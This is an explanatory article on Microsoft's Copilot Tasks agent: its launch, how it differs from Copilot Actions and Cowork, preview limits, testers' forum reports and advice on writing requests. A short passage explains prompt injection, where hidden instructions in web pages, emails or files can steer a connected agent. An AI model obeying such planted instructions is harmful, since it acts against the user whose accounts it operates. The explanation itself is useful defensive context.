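# How Microsoft's Copilot Tasks Carries Out Work in the Background

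## What Copilot Tasks is and where it came from

Copilot Tasks is an AI agent in Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for people signed in with a personal account. The user describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent does it on a cloud computer with its own browser while the user does other things. A job can run once or on a schedule. Microsoft announced Tasks on 26 February 2026 as a research preview, an early release to a small group to gather feedback before a general launch. Everyone else could join a waitlist.

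Microsoft's *Copilot Tasks* (2026) is a short blog post announcing the product, and much of it is about who the product is for. Microsoft wrote that it had designed Tasks for "everyone, not just developers or enterprises", and that it would work without anyone "manually configuring agents or MCPs". MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting an AI model to outside tools and data. Setting up such a connection by hand can put off people who don't write software. The phrase about configuring agents is the only place the post uses the word "agent". Elsewhere Microsoft prefers phrases like "AI that doesn't just talk to you, but works for you".

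### Chatbots, agents and some basic terms

A chatbot takes a message and returns a reply. Someone who asks it for a table for four on Friday may get a list of restaurants and a draft email, but still has to open the booking site and fill in the form. An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, checking the result of each step before picking the next, until the job is finished or it gets stuck. Microsoft's support page *Using Copilot Tasks* makes much the same distinction, saying that the user states a goal and Copilot plans and carries out the steps. The difference matters most when something goes wrong, because an agent can cancel a subscription by mistake, while a chatbot's error does no harm until a person acts on it.

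Programs usually communicate through an application programming interface, a channel that a company builds so that other software can send it structured requests. Tasks can also use the web page that the company built for people. According to Microsoft, Copilot works such pages by clicking, scrolling and typing, and it may take screenshots to interpret what is on them. The agent can therefore, in principle, fill in the contact form of a small plumbing firm that has no such interface. But it also has to deal with obstacles on the page, such as sign-in screens and checks meant to keep automated visitors out. Microsoft says Tasks may not work well on sites that restrict automated interaction.

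Copilot Tasks can work through connectors as well as websites. A connector is a link the user authorises between Copilot and another service, such as email, a calendar or cloud storage. The agent can use it to draft a message or look up an appointment, and the user can remove it in Copilot's settings at any time.

An approval is the user's explicit consent to a particular action before the agent takes it. In its launch post, Microsoft gave spending money and sending a message as examples of actions that require approval. Without approvals, the user would have to rely on the agent's interpretation of a one-line request, even for a payment.

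This arrangement is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file and hopes that the model follows them. The attack can work because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents through the same channel and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from a stranger's. If the attack succeeds, an agent connected to someone's mailbox can do more damage than a chatbot that gives a bad answer. Microsoft warns at the top of the support page that malicious hidden instructions may deceive Copilot.

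### Microsoft's overlapping names

Microsoft uses the name "Copilot" for many products, and three of them are easy to mistake for Copilot Tasks or for the product it belongs to.

Microsoft introduced Tasks in consumer Copilot, the general-purpose chatbot that people could sign in to with a Microsoft, Google or Apple account. Microsoft 365 Copilot was a separately licensed assistant for work and school accounts, connected to an organisation's documents, mail and meetings. In Windows Central's *Microsoft begins unified Copilot app rollout*, Zac Bowden described the two as aimed at different users until August 2026. That was broadly true, but some people used the Microsoft 365 Copilot app with a personal account, according to a Microsoft support page about the change.

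On 13 August 2026, Microsoft began merging its consumer and business Copilot apps. GeekWire's *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps* (2026) reported that the Microsoft 365 Copilot app would be renamed "Microsoft Copilot". Personal and work accounts stay separate inside the merged app, and Microsoft says that data does not pass between them. Because of the merger, "Copilot" may refer to different programs in articles from the spring and autumn of 2026.

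Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork on 9 March 2026, eleven days after Tasks. *Copilot Cowork*, the announcement, describes a product that sounds very similar. Cowork turns a user's request into a plan, which continues in the background in a sandboxed cloud environment, walled off from other systems. The difference at that point was that Cowork was for people using Microsoft 365 at work. It drew on their work emails, meetings and files under the employer's permissions and compliance rules, and left a record that the employer could audit. Kahn (2026), reporting for Fortune, wrote that Microsoft had built it on top of Claude Cowork, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, and Microsoft itself credits Anthropic's technology. Microsoft has given no such account of Tasks, and neither the launch post nor the support page names the model behind it or the model's maker.

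The two products have since become harder to tell apart. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026), a support page last updated in August, describes Cowork as a preview available to personal accounts and repeats whole passages of the Tasks page almost word for word.

### Copilot Actions, the earlier attempt

Copilot Actions is older than either, and it is the hardest to tell apart from Tasks. Microsoft introduced it in *Your AI Companion* in April 2025, around the company's fiftieth anniversary. A user could ask Copilot to book event tickets, reserve a table or send a gift, which it would do on "most websites", with Booking.com, OpenTable and eight other firms as launch partners. Tech Brew (2025) noted that the anniversary press materials never used the word "agent", although the feature seemed to draw on the same ideas as Microsoft's workplace agents. That May, Microsoft's *Make room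 for joy with Copilot Actions* (2025) already presented Copilot as an assistant that acts where others only advise. Nine months later, the company presented much the same shift, from chat to actions, as the start of AI's second chapter.

In Windows Central's launch report, *Copilot just launched a to‑do list that completes itself*, Bowden wrote that it was "not clear" how Tasks differed from Actions, but guessed that Tasks did more behind the scenes while Actions happened in front of the user. Pureinfotech's *Copilot Tasks pushes Microsoft’s AI beyond chat and into real work* compared Actions to smart commands and Tasks to delegated projects.

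Bowden's guess fits badly with what Microsoft had published about the web version of Actions. Microsoft's *Copilot Actions*, a page of questions and answers as it stood in July 2025, describes a browser that ran in the cloud and that Copilot operated with mouse clicks, scrolling and typing. More exactly, Copilot opened its own copy of Edge, Microsoft's browser, in a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. The user could pause the job, cancel it or take control of the remote browser, and Copilot asked for the user's attention before it bought something or sent an email. That is already most of what Microsoft later said about how Tasks uses the web. (Bowden did describe Actions as a feature of "recent months", which is an odd way to put April 2025. Perhaps the guess concerned a later version that worked differently.)

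The documented differences between Tasks and Actions are in features outside the browser. Tasks can repeat a job on a schedule, such as every week, while Actions users started each job from a menu in the chat box. Tasks can also use connectors and generate and edit files. The Actions page doesn't mention connectors, and each of its eleven sample prompts sends Copilot to a single named site to order flowers or arrange travel or a meal. Tasks also has its own view, where users can review and manage jobs, and it can store memories for use in later jobs.

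The help page's omission of unattended weekly runs is only weak evidence that the feature did not exist. But Microsoft used the page to explain how long it kept screenshots and what happened to them when a user deleted a conversation, and it would be strange to include those details and leave out weekly runs. This evidence favors Pureinfotech's reading that a cloud browser for single errands grew into a system for recurring jobs that work across a user's accounts.

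Tasks probably reuses the software behind Actions, since the two are similar, but Microsoft has not said so, and it doesn't mention Actions in the launch post or on the Tasks support page. Users will not be able to compare the two for much longer. Microsoft had offered Actions through a testing programme called Copilot Labs, which closes to each user as their account moves to the merged app, according to the company's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*.

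### The rivals in early 2026

Roth's (2026) report for The Verge, *Microsoft’s Copilot Tasks AI uses its own computer to get things done*, called Tasks an apparent response to four products: the agent mode in OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, Perplexity Computer, and auto-browse in Google's Chrome browser. ChatGPT's agent mode was available on paid plans, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Brings Agentic AI to its Consumer Chatbot With New Copilot Tasks*. Anthropic had unveiled Claude Cowork in January for work such as managing files and sending emails, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork tool is coming to Microsoft Copilot*. Perplexity Computer came from the AI search company Perplexity, while auto-browse ran on Google's Gemini model and was open to paying subscribers in the United States. Windows Report's *Microsoft Introduces Copilot Tasks to Turn AI Into an Autonomous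 Digital Worker* also compared Tasks with two programming tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. These comparisons concern what the products are for. Neither Roth nor Thurrott ran the same job through two of them, so their reports don't show which worked better. Microsoft also started with a much smaller audience than OpenAI. GeekWire cites an estimate of 38.5 million monthly users for the consumer Copilot app in July 2026, against a billion for ChatGPT.

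### What the sources are worth

Nearly everything known about how Tasks works comes from two Microsoft documents, and they are of different kinds.

The launch post is an advertisement. It lists attractive jobs that Microsoft says emerged as its staff tried Tasks in their daily routines, but it doesn't report how often those jobs succeeded or describe one that failed. In its assurance about consent, Microsoft says what it built Tasks to do but gives no evidence that Tasks reliably does it. Microsoft edited the post on 9 March 2026, but the example jobs and the description of how Tasks works match what Windows Central quoted at launch, so at least those parts appear to be original.

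The support page is the better source for almost any practical question. It describes the types of task, the actions that need approval, the data Copilot keeps and the ways a job can go wrong, none of which the launch post covers in detail. The page is undated, but it was online in mid-August 2026 and still described Tasks as a preview. A given feature may therefore have existed in February or been added in the following months. Microsoft also writes that Copilot "may" browse the web, capture screenshots or pause for input, so readers learn what the system can do but much less about what it will do in a given case.

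Independent reporting adds little on either point, because journalists covering the launch mostly relied on the announcement. About a week later, Jez Corden, in Windows Central's *This new Microsoft Copilot feature might actually make it ... good*, was still writing about what Tasks might be like "if it worked as advertised", and doubted whether to trust it with email. The Cowork support page is more recent and more detailed, but it describes a different product. Where it goes beyond the Tasks page, for instance on the buttons in an approval window, it isn't evidence that Tasks behaves the same way.

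## Who could use it, and with what limits

Microsoft gave a small group of people access to Copilot Tasks on 26 February 2026, but didn't say how many there were or how it had chosen them. People on the waitlist had to wait for Microsoft to invite them into what it called a testing programme.

Microsoft also promised to add people "over the coming weeks" before a broad launch. It did add some, and by May people were writing on its support forum that they had signed up for the preview and got in. But the broad launch appears never to have happened. There is no sign of an announcement, and Microsoft's support page still called Tasks a preview in mid-August, more than five months after the first testers got in.

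The missing announcement proves little by itself, because companies sometimes open a product to everyone without saying much about it. But a silent launch of Tasks would be odd given how Microsoft released Cowork, the version for work accounts. Cowork spent three months in Frontier, the company's early-access programme, and on 16 June Microsoft opened it to work customers worldwide with a long post, *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*.

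### Countries, accounts and price

Neither the launch post nor the support page mentions a country, subscription or price.

The claim that the preview was open only in the United States rests on a poor source. In May, an automatically generated answer on Microsoft's forum quoted a sentence, supposedly from Microsoft's information about one of its paid plans, saying that Tasks was "currently available in preview in the US". Apart from "in the US", the quoted passage is identical to the note on the Tasks support page. An older plan page may have included those words, but the forum's generated answers are too unreliable to confirm it. One linked Tasks to the Personal, Family and Premium subscriptions, and another, posted in a different thread less than two days later, said that Personal did not include Tasks at all. A US-only preview is unconfirmed, though it would be unsurprising, since Microsoft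 now restricts the personal version of Cowork to the US and Canada.

People without a Microsoft account may have been able to use Tasks, but the evidence is weak. Consumer Copilot accepted Google and Apple sign-ins, and Microsoft's support page for Tasks explains the training-data settings to people who log in with "a Microsoft Account or other third-party authentication". However, that could be standard Copilot wording copied onto the page.

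It is unclear whether testers needed a paid Microsoft 365 plan, and if so which one. The Personal plan covers one person, and Family covers a household. Premium, which Microsoft (2025) introduced at $19.99 a month, combined Family with an older AI subscription called Copilot Pro and had the highest usage limits then on offer. Two people who had trouble with Tasks in May got different answers about which of these plans they needed.

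### The weekly limit that did not reset

Ali (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Tasks Preview limit*, described joining the preview and using Tasks without trouble for about a week, then seeing a message that Ali had reached the weekly limit. Two weeks later, Ali still could not open Tasks on any device, although the rest of Copilot worked. Cen (2026) reported the same fault two days after Ali's post, in *Surface pro 11 using Copilot Task reach weekly limit and never refresh*. Both were paying for Microsoft 365 Personal, and Cen had bought it expecting a larger allowance.

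A different forum moderator replied to each of them. Ali's moderator attributed the problem to the preview, saying that while the service was still changing, users could reach limits earlier than expected and resets might not come on time. Cen's moderator thought the cause was "most likely tied to your plan rather than a bug". In this moderator's view, Tasks was part of Premium, and Cen had hit a cap meant for free users and would need to upgrade for full access.

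The practical advice also differs, since one user was in effect told to wait and the other to spend more. The second explanation doesn't fully fit the facts either. Ali had used Tasks for a week on a Personal plan, so access can't have required Premium. A weekly cap should also reset every week whether or not the user pays, so calling it a free-tier cap doesn't explain much if it never resets.

Cen's moderator may have confused Tasks with the older Copilot Actions. The moderator mentioned the two together and cited Microsoft's official plan comparison. An earlier version of that comparison, which Chipp.in reproduced in an article about Premium, has a row labelled "Actions (automate tasks)". It lists none for Personal and Family subscribers and "10 tasks per month" for Premium subscribers. Someone looking up Copilot Tasks in that table could mistake this row for it. Microsoft may instead have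 applied the Actions rules to Tasks, but then the limit should have been monthly, and both users saw a weekly one.

Both moderators were external staff and said they had no access to the systems behind a user's account, so their explanations are informed guesses. Neither thread contains a fix.

These two complaints can't show how common the fault was, but they do show that Microsoft let at least some Personal subscribers into the preview and counted their use by the week. The size of the weekly allowance is unknown, because neither user gave a number of jobs and Microsoft has published none. On its support page, Microsoft warns only that usage limits may change during the preview and may vary with "system conditions". It doesn't explain what happens to a scheduled task that comes due after the allowance has run out, which is a serious gap for anyone who wanted Tasks to watch hotel prices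 or apartment listings.

### The August merger

When Microsoft began merging its Copilot apps in August, the preview's testers were among the people it had to move. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Merges Copilot Apps as Features Disappear Starting Aug. 18* (2026) schedules the change for phones and the web from mid-August and for Windows and Mac from mid-September. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft is finally ending the Copilot app mess* adds that some Windows and Mac users could try the new app early, and that the two old apps would continue to exist during the transition. Microsoft updated accounts in batches, so for some weeks two people with the same subscription could have had different versions of Copilot.

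Most personal users had little to do. According to Microsoft's page on the change, the website redirected people automatically, while phone users had to download the updated app. Their chats, images and other content they had created with Copilot would carry over, and files from the old app would go to OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage.

That page doesn't mention Copilot Tasks. A slide deck or report the agent produced would presumably count as content, but a scheduled task is mainly a standing instruction, such as checking rental listings every Friday, plus any approvals the user gave during setup. Microsoft has not said whether those instructions moved, stopped or kept running out of view. It also hasn't said what happened to the memories Tasks could save about a user's preferences.

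Tasks is also missing from the features that Microsoft said it was retiring. The company's question-and-answer page on the retirements covers Group Chat, in which several people shared one conversation with Copilot; Mico, an animated character in the voice mode; and Copilot Labs, which had included Actions. Microsoft also retired Podcasts and Deep Research, a tool for writing long reports. It gave Deep Research users guidance that it did not give people with saved tasks. In *Deep Research is being retired in the Copilot app*, it pointed Premium subscribers to a replacement called Researcher, promised not to delete saved reports and explained that users could open them in Word.

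The omission has at least two possible explanations. Microsoft may have meant to keep Tasks going, or it may have thought a preview with few users didn't need a retirement notice. Microsoft also warned that some features might be "temporarily unavailable" while the new app rolled out, so a tester whose Tasks view vanished in September could not have told from its disappearance whether it was coming back.

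Even where Microsoft explained what would happen to people's work, its pages don't always agree. It wrote on the page about the merger that group chats would become individual chats and the history would remain available, but on the page about retired features it wrote that group chat threads and messages would not carry forward. Testers were taking a risk if they relied on a general promise about "content" and assumed that their saved tasks would survive.

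The merger also changed how people get early access. Microsoft expects to offer future previews through Frontier and an experimental site called MAI Playground, and doesn't mention the Tasks waitlist as another route. Free users can still chat and create images, up to a limit. Microsoft directs those who want to use agents or "tackle complex multi-step tasks" to buy a Microsoft 365 subscription.

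### Whether Tasks became Cowork

The clearest evidence of Tasks' current status is a table of Copilot usage limits that Microsoft updated in October 2026 and still had online on 1 December. The table lists ten features, including chat, voice and Researcher, but not Tasks. The last is Cowork, which is marked as a preview. Personal and Family subscribers can't use Cowork, Premium subscribers get "limited usage", and subscribers to Pro, a newer and more expensive plan, get "highest usage". According to a footnote, Cowork is available only in the US and Canada.

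Tasks and Cowork do nearly the same things for the same sort of customer, so Microsoft may have renamed Tasks. Microsoft very probably adapted the Cowork page from the Tasks page, and some of the reused text fits badly. The Cowork page lists deleting files among the actions for which Cowork will ask permission, then notes under limitations that Cowork can't delete files or folders in OneDrive. This isn't quite a contradiction, because Cowork might still be able to delete them elsewhere.

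But shared help text doesn't prove that the two products share software, or that one turned into the other. Cowork looks more like a work product that Microsoft extended to consumers than like Tasks under a new name. Microsoft was already selling Cowork to businesses before it offered a personal version, and it describes the two versions as having "similar features". Personal and work users open Cowork in the same app, from the same switch next to Chat. The Cowork page also leaves out two things that Microsoft describes for Tasks: the optional cookies that keep the agent signed in to websites and the memories it saves for later jobs. And when TechRepublic listed what Microsoft planned to combine in a still larger Copilot app, it included Cowork but not Tasks.

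Most likely, Cowork has taken over the role Microsoft had announced for Tasks, and Tasks has either ended or shrunk to a preview for its remaining testers. This is an inference, because Microsoft doesn't mention Tasks on the Cowork page or a change of name on the two pages about the merger and the retired features. Whether Microsoft renamed Tasks or replaced it with a separate product matters most to people who had recurring jobs. They could expect to find those jobs in Cowork after a change of name, but would probably have to set them up again after a replacement.

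### What people can use in December 2026

New users are unlikely to get access to Copilot Tasks. Microsoft has not announced that it closed the preview, so existing testers may still have access, which they can check in the Tasks view in Copilot.

For most people, the realistic option is Cowork, which is available in the US and Canada to anyone who has a personal Microsoft account and owns a Premium or Pro subscription. Premium covers up to six people, but only the owner can use its AI features, including Cowork.

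Pro costs $99.99 a month with no annual discount, or about $1,200 a year, while Premium costs about $200 a year, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Pro vs Premium* (2026). Office Watch called Pro's extras thin (three more terabytes of storage and a vaguely higher AI allowance) and advised most people to stay on a cheaper plan. Pro may offer more to somebody who mainly wants an agent, because Cowork is the only row in Microsoft's table where Premium subscribers get "limited usage". In the other rows their allowance is either "extensive", the same as on Pro, or "more". But Office Watch's main complaint, that the allowances are vague, applies to Cowork too. Microsoft attaches no number to "limited" or "highest", so a buyer can't tell in advance whether Premium would cover a briefing every morning. Because Microsoft bills Pro by the month, Office Watch suggests that people who keep reaching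 Premium's limits try it for one month and cancel if it isn't worth it.

Microsoft limits the use of its AI features in two ways. A feature limit caps how many times someone can use a particular feature within a set period, while AI credits are a monthly allowance to use across different apps. Microsoft doesn't specify which of the two applies to Cowork, or over what period.

Subscribers can check their plan and any current limits and credits by signing in to their Microsoft account and opening "Services & subscriptions". Cowork runs in a web browser and in the Copilot desktop app. If it is available, it appears at the top of the window beside Chat. Microsoft warns that availability also varies by platform and device, so having the right plan may not be enough.

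Former Tasks users can look for their old recurring tasks in Cowork's "My tasks" view, which has a tab for scheduled jobs. Any that carried over would most likely be there. A task that isn't there has probably stopped, but Microsoft hasn't confirmed this.

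## Choosing and describing a job

The user has to decide when a Copilot Tasks job will run, and Microsoft's support page describes two options. A regular task starts as soon as the user submits it and runs once. Microsoft's example is "Order pizza for my family tonight." A scheduled task runs at a set time, once or repeatedly, and the example is a weekly email about how Microsoft's shares have performed.

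Under the support page's definitions, a job that repeats every week and a job set for 9 a.m. next Tuesday are both scheduled tasks. Microsoft's launch post listed recurring and scheduled tasks separately, saying a task could be "recurring, scheduled, or run once". Since the Tuesday job also runs only once, "run once" presumably means a job that starts straight away.

If someone submits the pizza request as a regular task at ten in the morning, the agent starts then and has to find a restaurant that takes orders for the evening. Someone who wants the agent to check what is open at six needs a scheduled task. The request also leaves out the restaurant, the toppings and the number of people. The stock summary needs less guesswork, although "weekly" doesn't specify a day.

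Microsoft says on the Tasks page that users can edit schedules in the Tasks view, but doesn't explain how they first set the time. In Cowork, users write the timing into the request. Microsoft says Cowork then confirms the schedule and asks for approval before activating it.

### The twelve launch examples

The launch post contains twelve sample jobs in four groups. In the table below, a commitment is a booking, purchase or cancellation, which binds the user or changes an account. Microsoft doesn't list the services each job needs, so those entries are inferences from the job itself.

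| Group | Job | What starts it | Services it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring tasks | Find urgent emails, draft replies, unsubscribe from unopened promotions | Every evening | Email, unsubscribe pages | Draft messages, commitment |
| | Track apartment listings and book showings | Every Friday | Listing sites, email, calendar | Commitment |
| | Prepare a briefing on meetings, travel and use of time | Every Monday morning | Calendar, email | Document |
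| Document generation | Turn a syllabus into a study plan with practice tests | User's request | Syllabus file, calendar | Document, calendar entries |
| | Turn emails, attachments and images into a slide deck | User's request | Email | Document |
| | Compile job listings, tailor a résumé and cover letter to each | User's request or new listings | Job sites, résumé file | Document |
| Shopping, services and appointments | Plan a birthday party, book a venue, invite guests | User's request, then guests' replies | Venue sites, email, calendar | Messages, commitment |
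| | Compare plumbers' quotes and book the best | User's request | Plumbers' sites, email | Commitment |
| | Watch used car listings, contact dealers, book a test drive | New listing | Car sites, email, calendar | Messages, commitment |
| Logistics | Reserve a ride timed to a flight | User's request, then any delay | Flight information, ride service | Commitment |
| | Monitor hotel rates and rebook | Price drop | Hotel sites, existing booking | Commitment |
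| | List subscriptions and cancel unused ones | User's request | Email, subscription accounts | Document, commitment |

Eight of the twelve end in a commitment, if unsubscribing from a mailing list counts as one. The other four mostly produce something for the user to read, so a mistake does little harm as long as the user reads it before relying on it. Jez Corden of Windows Central, who had not yet tried Tasks, was thinking of safer jobs like these: putting share prices into a spreadsheet, collecting web addresses and finding timestamps in a podcast. Corden had recently asked the ordinary Copilot for share prices and a list of web addresses, but it replied that it couldn't get them.

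Some of the examples combine two jobs. In the evening email routine, the agent leaves draft replies for the user but unsubscribes from promotions "automatically". To do that, it has to work out which mail the user never opens, and unread status is an imperfect clue because some people read all they want of an email in the preview.

The birthday party is the most complicated of the twelve. The invitations depend on the date, the date depends on the venue, and the guests may take a week to answer. A regular task would have to stay open until they replied or finish before then, and Microsoft doesn't say how long one can stay open. It does warn Cowork users that complex jobs with many dependencies may not finish as expected.

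### Jobs that wait for something to happen

A few of the launch examples don't fit either kind of task neatly because they depend on events that nobody can schedule. The agent is supposed to rebook a hotel when the price drops, move a ride if the flight is late, and contact a dealer when a suitable car appears.

Microsoft doesn't say how often the agent checks for these events. The support page describes no task that waits for a condition, although "Watch used car listings 24/7" suggests that the agent never stops looking. The simplest way to build such a task from the documented features would be a scheduled task that runs repeatedly and compares what it finds with the user's condition.

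If Tasks works like that, the interval between checks matters a lot. Suppose a hotel cuts its rate for six hours and the agent checks once a day. If the cut is equally likely to come at any time, the agent has a one-in-four chance of seeing it. Checking every six hours would catch it, but that means 28 runs a week instead of seven, and Microsoft hasn't said whether each run counts towards the user's allowance. Flight delays are even harder to catch, because a daily check will probably miss one that the airline announces three hours before departure.

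A user can avoid some of the uncertainty by replacing the condition with a timetable that states how often the agent is meant to look, such as "check the rate at 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. every day until 3 March". The hotel job also needs a definition of a better price, since a cheaper room may be smaller or non-refundable. The agent should confirm the new booking before it cancels the old one, because a failure between the two steps could leave the traveller with no room.

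### Jobs that Tasks handles badly or should not do

Microsoft lists three kinds of jobs that may not work well: "highly sensitive or critical activities", advanced document layout or design, and anything on websites that restrict automated interaction. It doesn't define "critical" or say what counts as advanced layout.

Several launch examples come close to these limits. A ride to the airport is fairly critical, since the user could miss a flight without it. A "polished slide deck with charts" involves at least some layout. The third limit affects the most examples, because Microsoft says the user may have to take over for purchases and bookings, and half of the twelve jobs include a booking. In those cases the agent might search and compare options but leave the last form to the user, which is still useful but less than Microsoft promised in the launch post.

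Microsoft also tells people not to rely on Copilot for actions that require financial, legal, medical or other professional judgment. By that standard, someone could ask the agent to summarize a share price each week, but not to decide whether to sell the shares.

A stricter rule covers decisions about people. Microsoft says that nobody should use Tasks to make sensitive decisions that affect individuals, such as those about jobs, loans, insurance, housing or safety. Two launch examples involve jobs and housing, but in both the user is the applicant. The natural reading is that a renter may use Tasks to find apartments and a landlord may not use it to choose between tenants. Likewise, a job seeker may use it to tailor a résumé, but an employer should not use it to decide whom to reject. (Read very literally, the rule might also cover picking "the best" plumber, since that decides who gets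 the work. Microsoft can hardly have meant that.)

The privacy advice is harder to reconcile with the examples. Microsoft says users shouldn't give Tasks access to sensitive personal data that they wouldn't want it to use, including anything that might reveal their religion or health. Several of the examples need access to the user's mailbox, and most people's mailboxes contain a doctor's appointment or something similar. Microsoft also forbids using other people's personal information without authorisation, which is relevant to a party host uploading a guest list.

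Barry offered a simpler test in *Microsoft Copilot Tasks Stops Talking and Starts Doing*, a news analysis for the workplace-technology site Reworked. Barry considered the risk of an unnoticed failure manageable when the agent tracks apartment listings or unsubscribes from newsletters, but considerably more serious when it sends messages, handles money or makes commitments for the user. Microsoft's apartment example includes both kinds of work, because tracking the listings is low-stakes but booking the showings makes a commitment to another person.

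### What testers asked for and got

The most favourable hands-on account is Everyday AI's *Ep 741* (2026), a podcast episode from 25 March in which Jordan Wilson demonstrated Tasks on a competitive analysis. The episode also covers presentations, spreadsheets, recurring jobs and automated emails. The show notes call Tasks "fast, free" and mention sending it jobs by text message, a feature missing from both the launch post and the support page. They don't mention whether anyone checked the analysis for errors. A podcast demonstration is also likely to use jobs that suit the product.

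People who posted on Microsoft's support forum mostly had a worse time, as one would expect of a support forum.

In *Copilot*, a post from April, the user Butterfly@ (2026) described supplying an outline drawing of a bunny and asking for it on a letter-size page at exactly 6.13 by 3 inches. Copilot got the scale wrong and at one point returned a photograph of bunnies. Two of the three files then took 15 and 9 minutes, and the third had still not arrived when Butterfly@ wrote the post. This fits Microsoft's warning about layout, although placing one outline on a blank page is not advanced design.

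Cumbers (2026), in *CoPilot Reset Request*, had been impressed by an earlier plan document from an AI product, apparently Copilot. In June, Cumbers tried to produce a more ambitious one, a personal retirement plan. The ordinary chat helped prepare it and repeatedly offered to start a task that would produce the finished document. The tasks kept failing, one after about 14 hours, and used up Cumbers's monthly allowance. A retirement plan is close to the financial judgment that Microsoft tells people not to leave to Copilot, but the tasks failed before Cumbers could find out whether the advice was any good. Cumbers also hadn't known that Copilot was in any kind of preview, so by June some people may have been using Tasks without knowing they were part of a test.

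Other users couldn't start the job at all. Their posts describe a step that Microsoft's support page leaves out. After the user described a job in chat, Copilot could offer a "task card", and the work began only when the user clicked it. In *What is a Task Card and where is it sent?*, Beye (2026) describes asking Copilot for a Fourth of July party invitation, choosing one of three suggestions and getting an acceptable text layout. Copilot then told Beye to click "start" on a card that Beye couldn't find. The thread *there is no task card to click* concerns a résumé and cover letter for a healthcare chief of staff, a request much like one of the launch examples. Copilot had queued the documents and asked the user to click a card to create them.

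Another forum user told Beye that the missing card was a known bug and suggested starting a new chat, switching from the app to the website, or asking for the invitation directly, without using a task. Butterfly@ had found that the cards appeared only on the web, and the moderator who replied said that the web version supported them more consistently. The chat may also have been offering tasks to people whose accounts couldn't run them. Either way, someone waiting for a result should first check that the job has started.

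None of these testers described a booking, a purchase or a cancellation. Ali, whose preview "worked fine for about a week", didn't say what the jobs were. The testers' accounts therefore give some evidence about documents but almost none about bookings, purchases and other commitments, which make up most of Microsoft's examples.

### Writing a usable request

Microsoft's apartment example is, in full, "Track new apartment rental listings nearby every Friday and book showings". An agent could act on this, but it would have to fill in nearly everything that matters to the person moving. The fuller request below uses illustrative places, websites and figures, and either website might block the agent.

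> Every Friday at 3 p.m. Denver time, search Zillow and Apartments.com for one-bedroom apartments to rent in Capitol Hill or Cheesman Park, Denver. Include only apartments listed in the past seven days that cost no more than $1,700 a month, including compulsory fees, and are available by 15 February. Book viewings for the following week, on Saturday between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. or on Tuesday after 6 p.m. Check that my calendar is free and leave at least an hour between viewings. Book no more than two a week, starting with the cheapest apartment. Do not apply for an apartment, pay a fee or tell anyone my income. Then email me a list of every match with its address, rent, link and status: viewing booked, waiting for a reply, or not contacted. If you find nothing, or can't open one of the sites, tell me that too.

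If the request doesn't name an area, the agent has to decide what "nearby" means. It might use a home address from the user's email, which wouldn't help someone moving to another city. A listing site that estimates location from the internet connection could be further off, because the agent's browser runs in Microsoft's cloud and the estimate may point to a data centre.

If the request omits the maximum rent, the agent can include every apartment or infer a budget, perhaps from the current rent. Either could lead to viewings of apartments the user can't afford. Without the phrase about compulsory fees, the agent might treat a $1,650 apartment with a $120 monthly service charge as within the limit.

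If a request names no sources, the agent uses whichever sites it can find and open. It might miss the site where most local landlords advertise, or count the same apartment twice because two sites list it. If it reported few listings one week, the user would also find it harder to tell whether few apartments were available or the search had missed some.

A connected calendar doesn't reliably show when a user is free, but it seems to, so users can easily forget to state their free times. An empty slot may be when someone collects a child from school, and it rarely allows for travel across town. The agent would also have to guess whether the user is willing to view apartments during working hours.

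The cap on bookings does the most to limit the damage from a bad guess. Suppose twelve apartments match and each viewing takes 45 minutes with travel. Without a cap, an agent told to "book showings" could schedule all twelve, which would take nine hours, and the user would have to cancel most of them. With a cap of two but no order of preference, the agent would still have to guess which two to book.

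The last paragraph of the request specifies what the agent should report. If it didn't cover weeks without a match, the user couldn't tell an empty week from a failed search. Milan Parikh, a data architect whom Barry interviewed, said that a report reading only "subscription managed" wouldn't be enough, because people need to know what the agent did and how to reverse it. For an apartment search, the report needs at least an address, a time and a link.

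"Listed in the past seven days" is also deliberate, because the agent can apply it without a record of last Friday's results. The more natural "new since your last search" would require that record, and Microsoft doesn't say whether the memories that Tasks saves include what the previous run found. However, a fixed period loses some listings if the agent misses a Friday.

Detail matters more for a scheduled task than for one that starts right away. The agent may pause to ask for missing information, and someone who has just submitted a request is probably still there to answer. When a scheduled task runs at 3 p.m. on a Friday, the user may be in a meeting, and the job then has to wait or go ahead on a guess. Cowork's clarifying questions have a Skip button that lets it continue without an answer.

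The moderator who answered Butterfly@ recommended splitting complicated jobs into smaller ones and repeating the important constraints in each, because Copilot might not retain them from one step to the next. This was general forum advice, and the moderator cited no tests, but the apartment job is easy to split. The user can first run the search once, as a regular task with no bookings, and check whether the apartments match. If they do, the user can schedule the search for Fridays. The user can then book the first few viewings by hand, or add the booking instructions once the Friday lists have been right for a couple of weeks.

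## What happens on the cloud computer

A search without bookings is also the easiest job to follow from start to finish. Suppose someone in Boise, Idaho, has a leaking water heater and writes a simpler version of Microsoft's plumber example: "Find five well-reviewed plumbers in Boise who repair water heaters. Compare their ratings, call-out fees and opening hours in a spreadsheet, with links. Don't contact anyone or book anything." The user submits this as a regular task.

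### The plan

Copilot starts with a plan. For the plumbers, the plan might be to search for local firms, open each firm's website, note the fee and hours, look up the ratings and fill in a spreadsheet. Copilot can't settle all of this in advance, because it hasn't yet found the firms or checked whether they publish their fees. If two of the five don't publish them, it has to look for replacements or leave gaps.

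Microsoft hasn't said whether the user sees the plan before the work begins. The launch post says users can "adjust or refine as needed", but neither the post nor the support page explains how to do so while a regular task is running. In Cowork, the user can send another message during a job, and Microsoft says Cowork will change its approach in response.

Tasks may also have had several modes. Ten days before the launch, TestingCatalog's *Microsoft tests Researcher and Analyst agents in Copilot Tasks* (2026) described unreleased versions of Copilot that let users choose between Auto, Researcher and Analyst. Microsoft 365 Copilot already had agents called Researcher, for web research, and Analyst, for data analysis. Auto appeared to be a general agent that combined the browser control of Copilot Actions with longer research, so it would have suited the plumber job. If the report is right,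 it is further evidence that Tasks grew out of Actions. But the software was unfinished, and Microsoft mentions no modes in the launch post or on the support page.

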